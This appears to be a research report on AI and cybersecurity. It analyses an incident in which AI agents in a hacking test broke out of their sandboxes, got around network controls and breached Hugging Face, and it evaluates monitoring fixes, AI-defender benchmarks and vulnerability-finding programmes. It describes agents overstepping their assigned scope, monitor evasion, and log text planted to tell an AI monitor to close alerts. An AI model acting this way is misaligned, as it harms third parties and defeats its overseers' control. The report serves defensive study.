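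At the time of the attack, OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, but had concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs such as ExploitGym. After the incident, it reviewed the agents' reasoning from past training and tests. The evidence had therefore existed, but OpenAI lacked a system to analyse it in time.

### Would the new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI has deployed chain-of-thought monitoring since the incident. OpenAI says that if the system had been running at the time, it would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

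The dates make this plausible. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, so the page would have had to come by early on 10 July. A monitor that read their reasoning would have had plenty to detect before then, because agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet on 8 July, and two of them took control of the machines that contained their sandboxes on 9 July.

However, OpenAI made this finding itself, in hindsight. It says its reviews became better at recognising the behaviour seen in this incident because it now knew what to look for. A detector that recognises an attack its builders have studied may still miss a different one. OpenAI also gives no test method or false alarm rate for the finding. The false alarm rate matters because a monitor that paged someone about every ExploitGym run would also have caught the attack.

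OpenAI says that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the models' dangerous ExploitGym outputs. But ExploitGym requires models to write attacks, so those filters would probably also flag an agent that follows the rules. Staff running a hacking test need a monitor that can distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on anyone else.

A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, an alert reached the on-call staff, and they let the test continue. OpenAI's claim is about whether its monitor would have raised the alarm, but preventing the breach would have depended on what the staff did in the following day.

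OpenAI's other main claim is about auto-review, a feature of its coding product, Codex. When an agent tries to take an action that needs extra permission, a second model checks the action first and can block it or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

Whether catching most dangerous actions is enough depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose the reviewer catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions, and an agent needs five such actions to reach its goal. If a single flag ends the run, the agent would succeed about once in 100,000 runs, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If a flag blocks only that action and the agent can try again, the agent would need about ten tries for each action, or 50 in total. At their average pace on 11 July, the agents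 made 50 attempts in less than ten minutes.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that misjudges one harmful action will probably misjudge similar ones. Replaying old records also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked. Hugging Face observed that the agents changed methods when they were stopped and repeatedly returned to earlier leads. A blocked agent might have found another route that the reviewer did not recognise, or it might have given up.

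OpenAI also reports that in preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside the test at less than 1 per cent of the original rate when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in Codex. This is encouraging for customers, but less useful for the tests that caused the incident. OpenAI removes safeguards from those tests to measure what a model can do without them, and added instructions could change the result. A separate monitor that stops only actions outside the assigned scope would not affect the result in the same way.

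### What OpenAI changed

Several of OpenAI's changes are meant to improve monitoring. It is introducing common telemetry for all its research environments, covering identities and permissions, network activity and the systems that manage its clusters. It is adding sensors on individual machines to detect unusual programs and attempts to gain higher privileges. It is also placing decoys and automatically checking whether its controls still work. On 9 July the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI now wants several independent detectors to flag even failed attempts to get past network limits.

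Chain-of-thought monitoring now covers reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards, as well as tests of frontier models and internal coding agents. The goal is to cover every run in which a model can use tools. The monitors look for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

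Under this scheme, a serious case could run for about an hour after detection. At Saturday's average pace, the agents would have taken about 320 actions in that time. But they needed almost three hours to get from full control of one Hugging Face server to administrator rights over several clusters, so an hour's delay could still have left time to stop them before they gained those rights. The hour doesn't include any time before detection, and OpenAI describes the first 30 minutes as a goal.

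The duty to pause is the most important change because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop one. The new rule would still fail if staff treated an alert as a false alarm because the agent was only doing its hacking test. The sweep of 27 June did come from a test, but it had still happened. OpenAI is developing a severity scale that should help, because it will specifically cover attempts to cross boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify who may pause work or isolate systems, so that on-call staff do not have to settle this during an incident.

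This caution means false alarms will interrupt research. If a monitor often pages people about harmless runs, staff will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly, and the 30-minute rule will become a formality.

In August, OpenAI was still working on some of the new controls. One would end tests automatically if nobody answered a page. Another was a tool to find and stop every run of a particular model or test across the company. The version of the research model that staff found on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, shows why the company needs this tool.

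## Controlled tests of AI defenders

Researchers test AI defenders on recorded or simulated attacks so that they can compare a model's answers with what happened. Recent models do fairly well when an alert points them towards an attack, but badly when they must find one in raw logs. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, and none of the tests below is modelled on a frontier developer.

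### How AI detectors work

The simplest AI detectors learn a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it, so nobody has to describe the attack in advance. Suppose an engineer usually copies about 2 gigabytes a day from the company's code repositories, with a standard deviation of 0.5 gigabytes. A day with 6 gigabytes is eight standard deviations above the average and raises an alert, although a fixed limit of 50 gigabytes would allow it. But the detector also raises an alert when the engineer joins a new project, and a thief could copy slightly more each week, raising the baseline until the theft looks normal.

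Other detectors examine how events are related. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that learn the usual order of log entries, systems that group related events, and provenance systems, which trace cause and effect. A provenance system records which program started which, what files each one read and where it connected. If a document starts a command shell, and the shell reads a key file and contacts a new address, the system links those steps even if they are hours apart. All these detectors process the logs in a fixed way and cannot fetch more records when the evidence is inconclusive.

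Language models can compare records that have no common format, such as an email and a login entry, and can write rules for older detectors. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that turns published threat reports into candidate rules for cloud services. Of the items the system finds, 92 per cent are correct (precision), and it finds 98 per cent of all the correct items (recall). These rules cover only attacks that someone has already written about.

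An investigating agent reads an alert, queries a database and uses the records it gets back to write the next query. It keeps querying until it escalates the alert to a person, dismisses it or runs out of attempts. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) describes one run in which an agent took a user's ID from the sign-in records, searched two email logs for a related message, and used that message to find the account identifier it needed.

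### From exam questions to live logs

Early tests resembled written exams. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Meta and the security company CrowdStrike published in September 2025. A model received a record of what a piece of malware had done in a sandbox and answered multiple-choice questions about it. It got credit for a question only if it chose all the right options and no wrong ones. Models got 23 to 34 per cent of these questions right, compared with less than 1 per cent for random guessing. They got 43 to 53 per cent of similar questions about threat reports right. Models that reason at length before answering did not have the large advantage on this test that they have in mathematics and coding.

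The models in that test came out before GPT-5 and Claude 4, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The exam format is also a poor match for the job. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues that an exam doesn't require a model to find the right log or decide when to stop and escalate. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which tests whether models can detect insider threats, gives them 51 days of raw telemetry instead of prepared answers.

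ExCyTIn-Bench was closer to a real investigation. Researchers from Microsoft and several universities staged eight attacks, modelled on real ones, in the cloud systems of a fictional ski company. An agent had to answer questions about the attacks by searching 57 tables of logs. It earned a full point for the right answer and part of a point for finding an intermediate clue. GPT-4o averaged 0.293 points per question. In the 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 0.606.

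In a version with fewer attempts per question, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both the raw logs and the alerts, 0.213 with only the logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. The alerts helped partly because Wu and colleagues had built the questions from them. But real analysts also rely on alerts from earlier detectors to narrow their search.

*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, November 2026), the newest test of this kind, simulates a healthcare company with more than 300 employees and 600,000 logged events, as well as a larger technology company. It inserts attacks based on 74 scenarios. An AI agent starts from a single alert, such as a suspicious email, and must find everything the attacker did. The simulator also creates harmless events that look like attacks, such as a travelling employee logging in from abroad on a new device.

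Agents running on GPT-5.5 retrieved 89 to 97 per cent of the attack events, depending on how the researchers organised the agent's work. In their reports, the agents listed 82 to 88 per cent of the attacker's internet and email addresses, but only 61 to 72 per cent of the addresses they listed belonged to the attacker. A company that automatically blocked every listed address would block the wrong one about a third of the time. Tripling the number of harmless lookalikes barely changed the results, and the agents did much better than a script that ran a fixed set of expert-written searches.

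The agents were weakest on some of the attacks that should most worry a frontier developer. They retrieved only 56 to 83 per cent of the relevant events when an insider with valid access stole source code, and 50 to 66 per cent when an employee downloaded large numbers of files before resigning. No single event in these cases is malicious, so the agents have to notice an unusual volume, time or repository. They also lost track of an invoice fraud that unfolded over several weeks. Amouyal and colleagues work for a security company. Their comparison with human analysts is still under way, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

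*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on detailed machine logs from 51 scenarios on Windows and Linux computers, with similarly mixed results. Several models recognised exfiltration well and raised few false alarms, which is encouraging for protecting model weights, but only seven of the scenarios involved exfiltration. On the other tasks, the models often mistook harmless activity for an attack, apparently because they were too sensitive to odd names and large volumes of activity. Both are constantly present in a training cluster, where automated jobs create files with meaningless names and move terabytes between machines.

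Preparing the logs better can help. Anand and colleagues condensed them into short statements of which program did what to which file or address, reducing 1.2 million lines to about 5,200 in one scenario. Some models then did better on every task, and smaller models sometimes matched or beat larger ones.

### Hunting without an alert

Threat hunting means looking for an intruder before any detector has raised an alarm. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested this in April 2026 by giving five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no hint of what to look for. The models had to report the exact times of malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8 per cent of them on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour, such as stealing credentials. Claude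 reached that threshold in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

MSSP Alert's *new simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of ai models* gives the same model a very different score, an average of 46 per cent. The difference may come from what each score counts. An agent could detect most steps of an attack by finding one record from each, but still find only a small share of the records. *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reports that every model Simbian tested, including this one, failed the company's benchmark.

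Agents retrieved around 90 per cent of attack events in LEGION but flagged under 4 per cent in the test by Chona and colleagues. Special tools explain little of the gap. One type of LEGION agent still retrieved 84 per cent, down from 91, when it had only database queries and a service that identifies known malicious addresses. The scoring explains some of the gap, because LEGION counts an event once it appears in the agent's search results, while the other test requires the agent to recognise it as malicious. LEGION also used a newer model. But the most important difference is probably that LEGION's agents start with an alert, which gives them a name and a time to search for. An AI investigator therefore cannot replace the detectors that produce alerts.

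### Five hostile events in ten million

In the earlier example, a developer recorded ten million events a day and its rules caught all five hostile ones. A detector with the same 0.01 per cent false positive rate that catches only 90 per cent of hostile events would flag an average of 4.5 hostile events and about 1,000 harmless ones a day. Its precision would be 4.5 divided by 1,004.5, or about 0.45 per cent.

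If a second AI stage investigated each alert, keeping 95 per cent of the real ones and dismissing 98 per cent of the false ones, about 4.3 real alerts and 20 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to about 18 per cent. At ten minutes per alert, one analyst could review all 24 in about four hours.

The second stage also misses some attacks. Together the two stages catch 90 per cent of 95 per cent, or 85.5 per cent of attacks, and miss 14.5 per cent. More filters of this kind would further reduce false alarms, but could not recover an attack that an earlier stage had filtered out.

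A defender that misses one event may still detect the intruder from another. If all five events came from the same intrusion and the errors were independent, the chance of missing all five would be about one in 16,000. The errors are probably not independent, though, because an intruder quiet enough to avoid detection once will probably avoid it again.

Ten million events is also a modest number. *ProHunter* (2026) uses a dataset in which 1,000 Windows computers produced over 17 billion events in two weeks, or about 1.2 billion a day. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent would produce more than 120,000 false alarms a day. To keep false alarms to 1,000 a day, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one event in a million.

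Judging groups of events rather than single events can reduce the problem. ProHunter's developers linked events from several sets of logs into graphs and picked out 3,846 of these graphs for closer inspection. About 0.7 per cent of them came from attacks, compared with 0.00005 per cent of the events in the example above. When attacks make up a larger share of what a detector examines, it can wrongly flag a much larger share of the harmless items and still have useful precision.

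### Can a model sort the alerts?

Tsegai and colleagues ran a close equivalent of the second stage in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded telemetry through a standard monitoring platform and sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised, 225 of which came from an attack. GPT-4.1 investigated each alert by searching the surrounding records, then escalated or dismissed it. The researchers organised its work in five common ways, from a single pass with a few searches to methods that made the model review its own conclusions.

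Every method missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. The simplest method performed best, and asking the model to check its own decisions usually made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 and overturned 132.

Much of the trouble arose because the model often treated an empty search result as evidence that the activity was harmless, when it showed only that one search had found no records. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one returned something. With four of the five methods, it also gathered fewer useful records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Dismissals should require more evidence than escalations, because an analyst will look again at an escalated alert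 but may never see a dismissed one.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that divides the work among several agents. One plans the investigation and reaches a verdict. Another sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A separate judge either decides or asks for more evidence, and requires a stronger case to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same underlying model, this system missed only 3.1 per cent of attack alerts.

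The table applies these results to the example of ten million events, giving daily averages after the 90 per cent detector has run.

| Second stage | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Hostile events missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.45% | 10% |
| The assumed 95% and 98% | 4.3 | 20 | 18% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 in a single pass | 2.7 | 1 | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 with an independent challenge | 4.4 | 12 | 27% | 13% |

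The single pass raises the fewest false alarms but misses almost half of the hostile events. The system with an independent challenge does slightly better than the example assumed, so a model that is already old can meet those assumptions.

These results are not a reliable guide to performance on a real network. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules that flag failed requests to a web server. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 per cent of the attack alerts with no false alarms in this sample, a better result than any AI method in the study achieved. A defender would not have known this in advance, and on many networks failed requests have innocent causes. Because so many of the attack alerts came from these rules, the test mainly measures whether a model recognises one noisy kind of scanning. Only two alerts involved an intruder gaining higher privileges.

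Many of the harmless alerts were also easy to dismiss, such as successful logins to a mail server. False alarms from a good first detector would look more suspicious, so a second stage would probably dismiss fewer of them.

### Analysts with and without AI

Human analysts are an imperfect standard too. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) reports that three analysts who sorted the same unranked queue escalated 17, 24 and 62 per cent of its alerts. Their agreement was no better than chance. The study's four analysts made 13,798 decisions in eight sessions of about 45 minutes, an average of less than two seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to investigate any of them.

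The best evidence on how AI affects analysts comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, an agent that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. The control group worked without AI and received the emails in random order. The second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and received the emails it classified as malicious first. The third group received the emails in the same order as the second but did not know that AI was involved.

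Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes they skip every email the agent classifies as harmless. It also assumes the agent makes no mistakes, because it made none on the 93 real emails in the study. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times. Most of the gain came from not having to read harmless emails, and less than a quarter came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

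Bono planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to see how analysts would handle them. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the threat, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. Bono concludes that having people check emails the agent has cleared brings little benefit, because they tend to agree with the agent. However, the control group's results show that people can catch most of these mistakes if they do not see the agent's verdict first.

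An email is also a small, self-contained case, so the trial gives little indication of how much AI would help an analyst follow an intruder through a training cluster.

### Finding and fixing flaws

False alarms are less of a problem in hardening, because a computer can often check the AI's answer. If a model flags an input as crashing a program, the computer can run the program on that input. It can also test whether a proposed fix stops the crash without breaking anything else.

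DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this approach in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

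The teams had spent two years building those systems, which combined language models with conventional testing tools. General-purpose agents have done less well on their own. *ZeroDayBench* tests agents on finding and fixing 22 serious flaws that are new to them, and reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do this autonomously. All three models now have more capable successors, so this result may be out of date.

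### How an AI monitor can fail

Several of these tests draw their attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known techniques. The catalogue was probably in the models' training data, so a good score does not show that they would recognise an unpublished method. Baseline detectors can flag a new method only if it changes something they measure.

**Missing telemetry.** A model cannot find records that were never written. GPT-4.1 tended to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong, so an intruder who switched off logging on a server might make the model more likely to dismiss an alert. A simple precaution is to require the agent to confirm that the machine was sending records at the time before counting an empty search as evidence.

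**Hostile text in the logs.** Attackers control some of the text in a log, including file names, email subjects and the text a program sends to identify itself to a website. An intruder could name a file so that it reads like a note from the security team, saying that the activity is an approved test and the alert should be closed. A traditional rule ignores such a note, but a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and may follow instructions planted in the evidence. Tsegai and colleagues' results do not measure this risk, because the attack they replayed came from an existing dataset and was not designed to mislead an AI.

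An AI monitor is itself a target for attackers. It needs to read records from across the company, which can contain working passwords and keys. If it can also lock accounts or disconnect servers, an attacker who controls it can keep defenders from seeing what is happening and lock them out. The monitor also depends on outside software. If a monitor had connected to its model through the backdoored release of LiteLLM, the attackers could have copied its credentials.

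**Shared errors.** Adding a second model as a check helps less if it is similar to the first. Tsegai and colleagues' five methods had an average miss rate of 53.5 per cent. If their misses had been independent, about 10 of the 225 attack alerts would have escaped all five methods, but 26 did. The same problem arises when one model monitors another with similar training, because both may classify the same harmful step as acceptable. The monitored model may also hide its intentions. OpenAI reports that its newest model could evade reasoning monitors in adversarial tests.

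### Limiting what a failed monitor can cost

Some defenders add sensors that work on different principles. A meter that counts the bytes leaving a weight store does not read text, so nothing written in a log can make it miss a theft. Suppose such a sensor misses 30 per cent of attacks. Adding it to the two AI stages above, which together miss 14.5 per cent, would reduce the overall miss rate to about 4.4 per cent if the errors were independent. If it missed 60 per cent of the attacks that the AI had missed, because those attacks were quieter, the overall rate would be 8.7 per cent.

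Adding sensors produces more false alarms when any one of them can escalate a case. If an alert had gone to an analyst whenever at least one of Tsegai and colleagues' five methods escalated it, recall would have risen from 60 to 88 per cent, but analysts would also have received 14 per cent of the harmless alerts, or about 140 a day in the example. Requiring several sources to agree reduces false alarms. OrgForge-IT cites research in which linking email, server and network records reduced them substantially.

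Restricting permissions limits the damage when a monitor fails or an attacker takes control of it. A monitor can have read-only access to logs after another program has removed the passwords. A separate service can carry out the monitor's recommendations only if they are on a short list of permitted actions, so that a deceived monitor might disconnect one laptop but could never stop a training run. Restricting the permissions of the monitored agents limits damage in the same way. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research ranked detailed permission systems for AI agents as the third most important priority in AI security. One of the paper's authors runs a company that sells oversight tools for agents, although the ranking came from the specialists.

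Human review is the usual safeguard for severe cases. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a working security centre that limited its AI companion to collecting evidence from different systems and drafting reports, and left every final decision to an analyst. This prevents the AI from closing a case alone, but an analyst who reads a confident draft may be as easily swayed as the analysts in Bono's trial.

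Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts without showing the AI's verdict would avoid that influence, but it would find mistakes slowly. In the example, the second stage dismisses about 980 alerts a day and wrongly closes a real one every four or five days. Rechecking 50 a day is full-time work for one analyst, and even an analyst as accurate as Bono's control group would find one of these mistakes only about every three and a half months. The analyst would do more good by rechecking the dismissed alerts that involve the most valuable systems, such as the servers that hold the weights.

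## AI defence in use at developers and governments

Governments and AI companies already use AI to defend working systems, and most of the results they publish are counts of software flaws. A count is stronger evidence when the maintainers, the people who look after a program's code, have confirmed the flaws. They have little reason to accept a false report, because they would have to do the repair. A company that sells the model has a reason to choose flattering figures, even if every figure is correct.

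### Reviews by European agencies

In November 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, published a joint report on the use of frontier models to review 27 software projects. According to OpenAI's summary, maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95 per cent of them. The review used OpenAI's models, through its trusted-access programme Daybreak, alongside other models, and the 95 per cent figure covers all of them.

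Maintainers confirmed 84 of the 88 issues they received, which is good evidence that those 84 were real. It is weaker evidence of the models' accuracy, because people may have discarded poor candidates before any maintainer saw them. If reviewers had first discarded 200 false candidates, for example, only 84 of the models' 288 candidates (29 per cent) would have been genuine, but maintainers would still have confirmed 95 per cent of the issues they received. The 95 per cent figure also doesn't show how many flaws the models missed or how many of the 84 have been fixed.

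XBOW, a commercial system that tests software automatically, submitted nearly 1,060 reports to the bug-reporting platform HackerOne in the first half of 2025. Programme owners had confirmed and resolved 130 of them, or 12 per cent, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Some of the others may have been genuine but still waiting for a fix. The 12 per cent is a share of all reports filed, not just those assessed, which at least partly explains why it is so far below 95 per cent.

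ENISA also used an OpenAI model to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have published fixes for all four. The most serious, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. As Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* explains, the program did not check whether someone had already used an account recovery link. An attacker could therefore reuse an old link to reset the password and take over the account. ENISA and CERT-EU confirmed the work to Politico, so OpenAI is not the only source for this claim.

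In spring 2026, CERT-EU built its own system for testing applications, using publicly available models. Several agents each look for one type of flaw and add what they learn to a shared store. The system also writes a patch for each confirmed flaw. CERT-EU says that the system "consistently identifies real, exploitable vulnerabilities" in production-grade applications and that it reported all of them to maintainers, but gives no counts to support this assessment of its own tool. It also acknowledges that models can invent flaws, misjudge severity or propose patches that create new problems, and that checking their work still takes a lot of labour.

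### From a model's suggestion to a patched router

The Polish incident response team CERT Polska has published an unusually detailed account of this work. It used GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol to find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. One flaw let an attacker open a session with full administrator rights by using a username that began with a forbidden character.

CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) describes how researchers built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, with documentation and rules for safe tests, and chose which parts of the system to examine. Agents then created and restored machines, compared software versions, read technical standards, compiled code and wrote scripts to test possible flaws. One method that worked particularly well was to treat a connection as a series of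 stages and check what happened if a client skipped a stage, repeated it or took it out of order.

The team accepted a model's suggestion only after reproducing it on a real RouterOS system. They also ran negative controls, which are tests that should show no effect if the explanation is right. For the username flaw, a natural control would be an ordinary username, which should not give extra rights. The team then repeated the attack on a clean machine, in case changes left by an earlier experiment had affected the result, and assessed what an attacker could gain. The username flaw received a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

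Attackers were inside some MikroTik routers by 2 September 2026, a day before the company released its first patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH*. They combined two of six RouterOS flaws to take full control of devices whose remote login service was open to the internet. CERT Polska published its findings on 5 September, earlier than planned, because outsiders could already work out some of the flaws by comparing the old and new software. It confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen.

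This makes the Polish case stronger evidence than a count of flaws. Many flaws that AI finds might otherwise have stayed unnoticed for years, so fixing them may not have prevented any attack, but attackers exploited these. The discovery did not help the first victims, but later targets had a patch within a day or so of the first known attack. Without the team's work, MikroTik might have had to start its repair only after someone noticed the attacks, and nobody can know how long that would have taken. This reasoning holds only if the attackers found the flaws independently rather than through a leak.

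MikroTik's first fix for another of the six flaws, which affected how routers check digital certificates, was incomplete. MikroTik corrected the problem in later releases, and CERT Polska (2026) credits Robert Żegleń with reporting it.

Owners then had to install the updates. For the first time, MikroTik sent a phone notification to users of its app. On 5 September the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed devices, counted at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with the login service reachable, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication*. The scan did not check which devices were vulnerable, so the count gives a rough idea of how many needed the updates but not how many had received them.

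CERT Polska writes that the most laborious parts were preparing information about RouterOS, designing the laboratory, choosing directions and verifying the results. The models sped up the analysis in between. The notice gives no hours for these stages, so the team's overall time saving is hard to estimate.

### Developers' search programmes

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic has also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reported in June that the scans had produced 23,019 findings, and that Anthropic estimated 6,202 of them to be of high or critical severity. By then, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of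 them.

External security firms reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 findings and confirmed 1,726, or 91 per cent, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample. More than 1,000 of them, over half, turned out to be severe, while Anthropic estimated that 27 per cent of the whole set were. The reviewers most likely began with the findings that looked most serious.

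Outsiders cannot inspect most of the findings, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, a report from Sonatype, which sells software security tools, describes a partial remedy called a hash commitment. The finder writes up the flaw but publishes only a digital fingerprint of the text. After the patch comes out, the finder releases the text, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A match proves that the finder had written the report by the time the fingerprint was published. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the flaw is real until the text is released. A finder could also hide mistaken reports by never releasing them, unless someone counts the fingerprints that have no published text.

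The security company Trail of Bits runs a similar initiative for 70 open-source codebases and publishes a running total. By August 2026 it had filed 2,036 reports. The projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23 per cent, and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision. The total includes reports closed during triage, so some were not genuine flaws. The share fixed is higher than in Glasswing, but this doesn't establish that the approach works better, because the Glasswing figures date from June and projects had less time to respond.

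| Programme | Findings | Who confirmed them | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU review of 27 projects | 88 assessed | Maintainers confirmed about 84 | Not in OpenAI's summary |
| ENISA's earlier analysis | 4 | ENISA and CERT-EU, with public fixes | 4 |
| RouterOS research in Poland | 6 | The research team, on real systems | 6, one at the second attempt |
| Project Glasswing, June 2026 | 23,019 | Outside firms confirmed 1,726 of 1,900 | 97 |
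| Review of 70 codebases, August 2026 | 2,036 reports | No separate total | 466 |

Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender writes repairs for the flaws it finds, rather than only reporting them. It had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by the spring, according to CERT-EU. A fix that a project adopts is better evidence than a report, because a maintainer has accepted working code. OpenAI's comparable agent, Aardvark, found 92 per cent of the known flaws that people had placed in test repositories. Although this was a controlled test, it gives an estimate of how many flaws the agent misses, which counts from real projects do not.

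These programmes' totals can't be reliably added together, because two programmes may claim credit for the same flaw. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities. Not every rise in patches comes from AI, either. Whitehouse regards Microsoft's release of fixes for more than 1,400 flaws in October as a benefit of the current wave of discovery, but the total does not separate flaws that AI found from the rest.

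Most of these figures concern open-source software. This work helps frontier developers because every stage of their pipelines runs on such software. Readers can learn little from the figures about weaknesses that exist in only one company, such as the shared account with excessive rights that the agents exploited at Hugging Face. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Microsoft has added Mythos to its process for checking its own software during development. A developer could publish how many severe weaknesses its agents found in a training cluster, how many it confirmed and how quickly it fixed them, without naming any servers.

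### The queue after discovery

AI has shifted much of the work from finding flaws to dealing with them. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August that had risen to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each one took four hours, the monthly workload would have grown from less than a week of one person's time to almost two full-time jobs.

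Better security reports can still overload software maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, closed its paid reporting scheme in January because of worthless AI-written submissions, but by April he no longer considered those a problem. The share of reports that proved genuine had risen above its level in 2024, before AI tools became common, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Stenberg expected the good reports to overload maintainers even more, because they would have to fix the flaws rather than just reject the reports.

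*The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that supports much of the open-source software behind cloud computing, predicts that once projects can find flaws quickly, they will be held up by writing and releasing fixes. If AI speeds that up too, the next delay will be in installing the fixes. In an ENISA survey reported in Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), 45 per cent of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, so a flaw that AI finds within hours can stay open on a customer's network for months.

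Installing patches faster has its own risks. In November, a network at the US National Security Agency went down after staff patched serious flaws in PHP that AI tools had helped researchers learn to exploit. ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026), a digest of press reports from an Australian think tank, also relays a claim that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed systems at the agency and on Wall Street. That claim comes from three unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it illustrates why operators test patches before installing them.

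OpenAI and Cisco have released Shirudo, a tool that helps protect Linux machines from a known flaw while their owners prepare the full patch. It works without a restart, by loading a small program that blocks the particular behaviour an attacker needs, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This shortens the time a machine is exposed but leaves the flaw in place. A person still has to check that the block does not stop legitimate work.

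### Why monitoring is harder to count

Live monitoring rarely produces results as definite as those from patching a software flaw, which a second person can test before and after the patch. If a system blocks a suspicious login, nobody learns whether it came from an attacker or an employee on holiday. If a year passes without a known intrusion, the monitor may have worked, no serious attacker may have tried, or an intruder may still be inside. Bulgaria's government could have reported several years without a known intrusion while attackers were inside its networks.

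NATO's communications agency uses OpenAI's security models to help protect the alliance's networks. OpenAI reports that this work has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, enough for 3,000 attempts at one of AISI's simulated networks at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The figure is good evidence that NATO uses the models heavily, but it does not show how many flaws or intruders they found.

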